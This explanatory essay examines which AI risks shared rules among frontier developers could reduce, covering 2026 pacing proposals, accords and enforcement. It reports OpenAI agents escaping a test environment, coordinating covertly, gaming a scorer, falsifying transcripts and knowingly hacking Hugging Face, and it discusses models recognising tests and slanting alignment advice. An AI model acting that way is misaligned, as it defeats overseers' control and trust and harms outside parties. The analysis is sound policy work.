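# Which AI risks shared rules among frontier developers can reduce, and whether such rules can be enforced

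## What frontier developers are and why shared rules are under discussion

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability. In late 2026 only a handful of companies qualify. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) at the top. Meta and Microsoft also train large models. Chinese developers follow, often with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. By July those models were closing the gap with the American "labs", as the industry calls such companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

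During 2026 the heads of several of these companies began to call for shared rules. A shared rule is a requirement or limit that several frontier developers accept on the understanding that the others do too. For example, they might agree not to train a model beyond a certain level of capability before showing that its safeguards work. Most of the calls concern pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up.

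### How a developer makes a model

Developers start with pretraining, in which they train a neural network, in effect a huge collection of adjustable numbers called parameters, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the parameters slightly to make the right continuation a little more probable, and they repeat this step a vast number of times. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely continuations. The logarithm of perplexity is the usual training loss, which the adjustments are meant to reduce.

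Developers do not write an AI model's behaviour line by line. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls AI "grown more than designed" and compares studying its inner workings to neuroscience.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks with a checkable outcome, such as repairing a faulty program, and training strengthens the behavior that led to high scores. Developers use the same method to teach the model how to behave, usually with another AI grading its actions against written principles. Pachocki reports that this can work very well in the average case but depends heavily on which situations the training covered.

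Today's models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These chains are an important source of monitorability, or how well people can follow and check what a model is doing and why. OpenAI tries not to train on the chains directly, so that training never rewards a model for hiding something in them. Even so, Pachocki says the company can rely on them less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

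Testing, internal use and release come last, and they overlap. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities, use it on their own code and experiments, and sell access to it if they judge that safe. Some very capable models are never released, so a rule that covered only releases would not apply to them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models behind a break-in at another company in July 2026 was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

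### The dangers behind the proposals

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend and people cannot reliably stop it. In the July break-in, OpenAI's agents got out of a locked test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The damage was small. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that is more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

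Misuse requires a person with bad intentions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in the first weeks of a defensive project called Glasswing. Defenders can patch such flaws, but an attacker with an equally good model could find them and use them to break in. A model could also help someone engineer a pathogen, which Pachocki lists among the things AI could come to enable.

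Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. AI systems already do some of this work routinely. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. That figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the thinking, and Anthropic acknowledges that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

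Runaway self-improvement would begin if models also took over the choices people still make in developing them. Each generation might then build the next faster than people could examine it, and a fault too rare to worry about in one model could become common in later ones. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported doubts that it was close.

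### Why one company's caution may not be enough

A developer that sees these dangers can slow down by itself. OpenAI did so in August, when it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Such a pause holds back whatever danger the company's own next model would have posed, but it does nothing about a competitor's next model, and the competitor may take the lead in the meantime. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark concluded in the Anthropic piece that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint one. If the new front-runner is less careful, everyone could end up less safe.

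Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Two labs might both prefer slowing down together to racing, yet both end up racing, because racing gains the lead if the other lab slows and avoids losing it if the other lab races. A promise to slow down does not remove this incentive, since a lab that defects, meaning it breaks a shared rule while others keep it, gets the lead to itself. Favaro and Clark add that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

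Companies already set rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These policies typically set capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability that trigger a duty, such as showing that safeguards work before going further. But a company can change its own framework, and that framework doesn't bind its rivals.

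Under a shared rule, a company and its rivals all promise to do the same thing. No government enforces the rule, so a company that breaks it risks its reputation and the collapse of the arrangement, but not a fine. A law can impose penalties and applies even to companies that never agreed to it, but only within the jurisdiction of the government that passed it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is one such law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit that act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A treaty binds governments, and each must then hold its own companies to the terms.

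Amodei's plan covers most of this range. It starts with one company's promise to admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's offices, systems and staff. The next step is common standards and limits among developers in democratic countries, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The last step is an understanding with authoritarian governments, which he says would be hard to verify.

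### From June to December 2026

Proposals for a joint pause predate the current discussion. *Coordinated Pausing* examined how frontier developers could pause together if one of them discovered a model with dangerous capabilities. It cited a survey of 51 people in which 93% thought labs should pause in such a case. An open letter in 2023 also called for a pause. Amodei thinks that call made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying how they went wrong.

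In a piece Anthropic published on 4 June 2026, Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that Anthropic expected to do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The press overstated this. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause, and noted that it was also preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had set out a different view on 3 June, that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and private companies should not do so alone. By mid-July Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three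 supported independent testing and a body led by the United States but disagreed about Washington's role.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. A week later, employees of frontier companies released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that society might need more time, that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist.

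The list grew quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a plain-text copy of the site by the GitHub user akrolsmir, listed 1,134 signers on 28 July: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. The number had passed 1,300 by 4 August, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), and the blogger Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

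OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing. The same post includes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. So the statement is good evidence of the views of many senior researchers but rather weak evidence of the views of the workforce as a whole.

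The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signers disagreed with one another, citing comments that 70 of them left. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved, whereas Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks were too serious for voluntary commitments and asked for binding regulation. Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, feared that many slowdown proposals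 would put control of AI in a few hands. From outside the companies, Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI complained that the text played down the chance of AI destroying civilisation.

Pressure kept rising through early September. On 4 September, state lawmakers called on all frontier labs to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, and added that such a framework would not replace government action (New York State Assembly, 2026). Two days later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. An Anthropic researcher also resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity.

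Then, on 12 September, four rivals broadly agreed in public within nine hours. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the frontier needed pacing, and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Berkowitz described this as an endorsement of slower development by the four biggest labs, which is fair up to a point, but the replies were only short posts. Altman did take up one specific point, saying that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

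Objections came the same day. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the effort would look like an attempt at regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they should restrain. Others argued that slowing down would let China catch up. Amodei partly accepts this, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead.

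On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The body would be modelled on the US regulator of brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In a policy statement after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI promised to build voluntary standards "with or without government support". The three companies now plan to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

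There is agreement on the direction but no agreed text. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the public positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the start of November and found varied proposals but no clear rules. A month later the competing proposals were more definite. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wanted developers to prove their safeguards at successive shared thresholds, starting with monitorability, according to a summary of their post in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Amodei wanted a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), and Sacks again called it regulatory capture.

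How much shared rules could achieve depends first on which risks they can reduce. They act directly on avoidable risk, which comes from choices developers could make differently, such as skipping tests or moving too fast. Irreducible risk would remain even if every frontier developer followed the best known practice. Nobody has settled how much of the risk is avoidable. The effect of shared rules also depends on whether developers would keep following them once doing so became expensive, given that they compete for the same customers and cannot easily check what happens in each other's data centres.

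## Which risks developers can avoid and which would remain

The line between avoidable and irreducible risk depends on what people know how to do. If researchers found a reliable way to check a model's motives, some risk that is irreducible today would become avoidable. The line also depends on companies continuing to build more capable models. A company can always avoid the danger of its next model by not building it, and a worldwide halt, which goes further than pacing, would delay much of the irreducible risk for as long as it lasted.

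People who argue about shared rules tend to put the distinction in other words, and Amodei (2026) comes closest to it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He accepts that nobody can bring the risk to zero but thinks the right choices can make it "very small".

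Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that developers can do a lot on their own to improve the situation by strengthening their safeguards, slowing down where necessary and publishing evidence about the dangers. But he believed that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. Pachocki, who is at OpenAI, took much the same view. He said the company would hold back further scaling on its own when it had to, but he thought broader measures were necessary.

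### Sorting the risks by who can reduce them

Together, these views suggest four groups of risks: those one developer can reduce alone, those that fall only if all the leading developers act, those that arise outside the leading group, and those nobody yet knows how to reduce.

A developer working alone can do most about accidents inside its own systems. If its test environment leaks, or nobody is watching its agents at night, it can fix the problem without asking anyone, and the fix works whatever its rivals do. It can also protect itself against theft. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argued that labs should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their research secrets and their models' trained parameters. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) while a lab was still developing it. Slowing down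 would then be too risky for the lab, even if it saw its own models going wrong.

A single developer can only partly control the risk of misuse. It can train its model to refuse to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and test whether users can get around the refusals. That works well while no other company has a model as capable. Once several do, an attacker refused by one model can try another, so everyone's protection is limited by the weakest safeguards among those models.

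Haste is harder still for a single company to address, since slowing down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. The problem is most serious with automated research that nobody checks. Christiano thinks that within six months of full automation, AI research could make more algorithmic progress than it has since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. He expects that this would produce superintelligence. He is very uncertain about when full automation will arrive, with a range from several months to several years. If four companies are able to start such a process, three of them cannot prevent it just by refraining.

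People disagree sharply over what a single worried company should do about this. In "Against SURA", the blogger Scott Alexander argues against the idea that such a company must stop at once, whatever the others do, a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander contrasts Plan A, working for a global pause, with Plan C, which covers everything else. Alexander supports Plan A but expects it to fail, and he fears that stopping alone would ruin the chances of Plan C.

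*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a passage in which Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause arranged among the companies most worried about alignment. Failing both, he wants those companies to stay ahead, work on the safety of their most powerful systems, and release them only when less careful rivals are about to overtake them. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) objects that this amounts to an openly domineering race, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate. Alexander's order of preference makes sense if much of the danger comes from the race itself, because most of the danger would then remain if one company stopped alone but not if companies paused together.

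Some danger comes from people outside the leading group, such as criminals or trailing developers in China and elsewhere. A promise among four American companies doesn't bind these outsiders. Pachocki thinks a very capable agent deliberately trained for crime would probably go beyond what its operator intended and might become more malicious.

Frontier developers can reduce outside danger indirectly, through defensive work such as Anthropic's Glasswing project. Pachocki considers the need for defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but he does not think it excuses recklessness. It is also a problem for supporters of pacing, because a rule that slowed the models would slow the defensive work too.

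Other risks would remain because no developer has a remedy for them. The main one concerns generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. Generalisation matters more as models become more capable, because they work in more unusual situations. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation and is unlikely to develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI. One current method relies on the model learning good conduct from examples in its pretraining text. In his view, this method is weak because further training on very hard objectives can teach the model to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

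Testing may not settle the matter either. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher at OpenAI argues that models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that people are losing the ability to evaluate them without the models suspecting a test. A model that recognises a test can behave well in it regardless of how it would behave elsewhere, so running more tests of the same kind does not help. The researcher concludes that pacing alone will not adequately limit the long-term risk.

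Christiano expects some progress over the next few generations of models from grading their work better and blocking the tricks that let them score well without doing the task. But he told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves during rapid self-improvement. The OpenAI researcher doubts that people could trust that solution, because models may already be close to slanting their advice about alignment.

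When a danger has no known remedy, shared rules can only forbid the dangerous step until someone finds one, or allow more time to look. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If he is right, a pacing rule would both prevent haste and make some otherwise irreducible risk avoidable.

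### An invented example

Some arithmetic helps to show how the two parts of the risk combine. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that there is a 4% chance of a catastrophe that no developer knows how to prevent. Four frontier developers each add a further 1.5% through avoidable haste, and all of these chances are independent. The world then has to escape five separate dangers, and the total risk is

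1 − 0.96 × 0.985⁴ ≈ 9.6%.

Adding the risks would give 10%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where two things go wrong. If three of the four developers comply with a rule that removes their haste, one factor of 0.985 remains and the risk is 5.4%. If all four comply, the risk is 4%, and the rule cannot reduce it further.

This assumes that the three carry on when the fourth breaks the rule. They might instead decide that the rule is dead and go back to their old ways, which changes the results a good deal:

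| Developers willing to comply | Risk if they carry on regardless | Risk if one defection ends the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| 0 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

The fourth developer's compliance lowers the risk by 1.4 percentage points in the middle column and 5.6 in the right-hand one. Fragile rules also do worse when it is uncertain who will comply. If each developer has a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others, all four comply only about 66% of the time. The average risk is then 4.6% if the rest keep complying after a defection, and 5.9% if they stop.

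There can still be good reasons to make a pause conditional. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, by the AI safety researcher Irving (2026), defends a plan in which one lab stops its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if the others do not follow. The option to resume lowers the risk of going first, so a lab may be more willing to do it. Irving concedes that conditional pauses are not simple to agree on, because a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing. In the right-hand column of the table, a mistaken belief that a lab had defected would do as much damage as a real defection.

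The result also depends on the assumption that the developers' risks are independent. If all four use the same training method, and the 1.5% is the chance that this method would be disastrous in anybody's hands, the total risk is 5.4% with four careless developers and stays at 5.4% until the last of them complies. Real companies are probably between the two cases, since they use similar methods but also make their own mistakes.

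### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 incident is a useful test of this division between avoidable and remaining risks because outside investigators reconstructed much of it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to exploit a flaw in a program and capture a secret code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. It also mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents given impossible tasks were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. These agents noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used,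 and one agent set up a message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had joined it by 13 July, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. They also wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them, so they tried to fool it, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances to gather information for the rest. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

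The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped to find other runs of the test there, with clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working login details for the site exposed on the internet, and the next day agents could run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they went ahead because they expected it to help the other agents on the board. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

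Simple rules would probably have stopped this at several points, though the investigators did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes, so this is an inference from their account of events. If a rule had required OpenAI to have an outside team attack the isolation before the test, the team might well have found that the agents could communicate through the software store. Checking that every task had a solution would have removed the usual reason for cheating. More than two days passed between the first message on the board and the main attack, plenty of time for a monitoring system to raise an alarm and for somebody to stop the run.

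OpenAI could have taken each of these precautions alone, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that it needed its rivals' agreement. The incident is therefore weaker evidence for shared rules than its prominence in the debate implies. Pressure to keep up may have made OpenAI careless, but the investigation did not cover this. The better argument for a shared rule is that it would spread the lesson to other companies. Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, and thinks every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

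The exposed login details are a different sort of failure, because a rule among frontier developers can't make everyone else on the internet careful with passwords. Agents that search hard enough will keep finding exposed logins.

No simple rule would have dealt with the agents' readiness to join an attack they recognised as wrong. The OpenAI researcher agrees that basic measures could have prevented the break-in, but argues that even someone who knew in advance about every mistake OpenAI made would not have predicted this behaviour, least of all the agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves for the group. Pachocki points out that the agents kept to one limit by not trying to deceive people into giving them access. They ignored other limits that followed from the same values. A rule can require developers to build agents that respect the spirit of their instructions, but developers do not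 yet know how to guarantee this.

For this reason, researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Cotra, speaking only for herself on her blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. With a limit on capability, agents like these could still misbehave, but they could do less harm while researchers looked for the cause.

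### How large the avoidable share is

No one in the dispute has published a measurement of how much of the risk is avoidable and how much is irreducible. Christiano estimates the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. These figures cover avoidable and irreducible risk together, so his 4% is unrelated to the 4% in the invented example. He warns that the figures express his own beliefs and do not come from a model.

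Amodei is optimistic because developers have many choices. In his account, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company holds it back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-built AI will be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely.

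Developers can influence most of the things on that list, but their influence may not be enough. Looking inside a model, for example, depends on science that is still incomplete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his conclusion without arguing for it. He calls Amodei's position a theory of "operational excellence", in which good management and moderate caution make the risk acceptable. He grants that this is roughly true of today's systems, where safeguards solve most of the problems. He doubts that it holds for superintelligence, and he considers even the standard that Anthropic holds up for others "woefully inadequate". But in his reply to Alexander, he wrote that aligning AI during a race might prove either close to hopeless or difficult but quite doable.

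The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, makes a related criticism of the companies' safety frameworks. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* examined five documents, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It concluded that they fall short of the basic standards of risk assessment in mature fields, where even the worst accident would be far smaller than human extinction. AI systems might also work to defeat an assessment, which the things assessed in those fields cannot do.

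MIRI judged versions of the frameworks dating from between December 2023 and early 2025, so its verdict may not fit every current one. Much of the criticism is also compatible with developers being able to avoid a large share of the risk. If companies fall short of what other industries already do, they could remove that part of the danger by copying those industries. The objection that an AI system could undermine its own assessment is harder to answer, because other industries' products don't do this and those industries have no standard practice for it.

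In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which implies that good training and safeguards may not deal with the whole danger. Even a system that meant well could be beyond control if people could no longer follow what it was doing or judge whether to stop it. A capability limit would keep such a system from being built. How much it would achieve depends on where the limit is set, and Altman and Brockman want it to move over time. The education writer Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called their proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

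The economics blogger Nicholas Decker thinks the danger is mostly manageable and further off. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He argues that AI systems do not yet have the robots to keep themselves running after a catastrophe, and that each new model takes so much computing power that a sudden leap is unlikely. He thinks companies can lower the remaining risk by spending more on monitoring and by delaying when a situation looks dangerous, if they have enough of a lead to do so.

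Decker's point about computing power is a fair objection to the old story of a program that improves itself until it takes over the world within hours. It has less force against Christiano's version, which takes months and runs on the large data centres that developers already have. Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain and concludes only that the feedback from automated research might be strong enough to overcome limits on computing power. If it is, the share of risk that developers cannot avoid could grow quickly, because models would improve faster than anyone could learn to control them.

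It is also hard to tell whether the irreducible share of the risk has shrunk. Amodei calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong, and expects researchers to learn a great deal from them if they have time. Decker doubts that anyone will ever know that alignment is solved, since people would have to rely on other AI systems to check. He is comfortable with that and compares it to language, where people communicate even though nobody can prove that two speakers mean the same thing by a word. The OpenAI researcher is much less comfortable, and expects developers to create measures of alignment on which scores rise, as they do on every other benchmark, because training increasingly rewards models for seeming aligned. A company could then pass every test that a shared rule required without reducing the danger.

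## What the proposed rules would require

How easily a company could do that depends on the wording of the rule, which has to specify when a duty begins, what the company must then do, who checks, and what happens if the company doesn't comply. Seven proposals made between 2023 and the end of November 2026 vary widely in how much detail they give on these points. Companies have signed two of them. The other five are still invitations, although Anthropic has begun to follow parts of its own proposal.

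### A pause after a failed test

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a five-step scheme. It starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer pauses work. The other developers learn of the failure and pause too. Researchers then find out why the model failed and add safeguards, and work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold.

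The pause would cover more than training. The developer would stop offering the failed model, and every participant would restrict access to similar models already on sale and hold back related research papers. Nobody can restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded, so Alaga and Schuett conclude that participants should not release frontier models with open weights, though they are less sure whether companies should stop the related research itself. During the pause, the developer would isolate the failed model and guard it against theft, which might one day require military-grade security.

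The proposed rules for pausing when a model fails a test come in four versions, from voluntary to compulsory. In the first, a company that refuses to pause faces only public pressure. In the second, developers agree beforehand to pause under certain conditions. If they made the agreement legally binding, a company that broke it could be liable for breach of contract. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom pause if any one model fails. The auditor can report the failure to the other developers, so competitors don't need to talk directly. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause, probably with fines for companies that skip them.

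A developer could avoid failing a test by not running it, so Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting employees who report skipped tests, or giving an outside body the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. The second idea resembles the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed three years later.

Alaga and Schuett do not say what result counts as a failure. They want a high threshold, because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that a dangerous model gets through, and they leave the exact level to later work. They also do not settle how similar another company's model must be before that company has to stop. They give the discovery of software flaws as an example of a dangerous capability, and defenders have since used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws. One reader of the scheme could conclude that every frontier developer should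 have paused at that point, and another that the defensive use was a good reason to carry on. A usable threshold would probably have to consider who can use a model, as well as what the model can do.

### Amodei's three steps

Under the plan that Amodei published on 12 September, embedded evaluators would be on site all the time, whether or not a model had failed a test. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models, looking at the training process as well as the finished product. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and he asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

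He calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing, which explains why the plan lets them arrive before there is a common rule to check companies against. Until there is one, they can only compare each company with its own policies, so a company with weak policies could get a clean report.

In the second step, developers in democratic countries would set the common rule, made up of shared safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The limits have no numbers yet, and their effect depends heavily on what "unchecked" means. Amodei defines pacing as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators have time to confirm they have done so. By that definition, a company that did the safety work quickly could move on sooner.

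AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction. This definition focuses more on timing than on safety work. A rule based on it would give everyone else time to prepare, even if the developers were ready early. Outsiders could probably check compliance more easily than under a rule based on Amodei's definition, which would reward companies for getting better at safety.

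The third step is global. In his November essay, Amodei says the United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety while holding firm on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips. He welcomes White House moves towards a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents. A hotline is about the least that two governments can agree on, because neither has to limit its models or let the other into its data centres. A limit on training would restrict both countries' models, and they might well have to open their data centres to each other to check compliance.

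Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but he worries about who would control the pace of development. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote the essay, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. This objection applies most to the second step, because the companies would help write the limits that bind them. It applies less to the first step, as long as a company cannot dismiss an inspector it dislikes.

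### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. The signers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's AI company and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

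1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
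4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies have their financial accounts audited in much the same way. But financial auditors have detailed accounting standards to work from, and the AI companies have yet to write an equivalent, though they agreed to meet regularly to do so. Until they finish, an auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models for dangerous behaviour, but there would be no agreed limit on how much of it is acceptable.

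None of the four layers limits capability or speed. The auditors report to the company's own board, so competitors would learn little about each other's compliance unless the companies chose to publish the results. There is also no penalty for breaking the commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump, who called the deal "morally binding", praised the companies' self-policing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the deal a start. The signers accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

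In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is fair to the enforcement but a little unfair to the content. The first layer addresses the kind of accident that had just happened at OpenAI and, unlike many earlier rules, applies before release. Amodei has since written that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. This is too generous, because an outside auditor can assess a company's controls on an occasional visit, without the continuing, employee-like access that he wants.

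The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

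The words "where appropriate" seem to let the company decide about testing. The alerts could be more useful than the testing commitment. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in ten days after its agents first ran commands on that company's servers, and other developers could have used those days to look for the same behaviour in their own systems. Neither Google nor Meta signed the Paris Call, and Microsoft did not sign the White House accord, so the two documents together don't give the big American developers the same duties.

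### OpenAI's limits on capability

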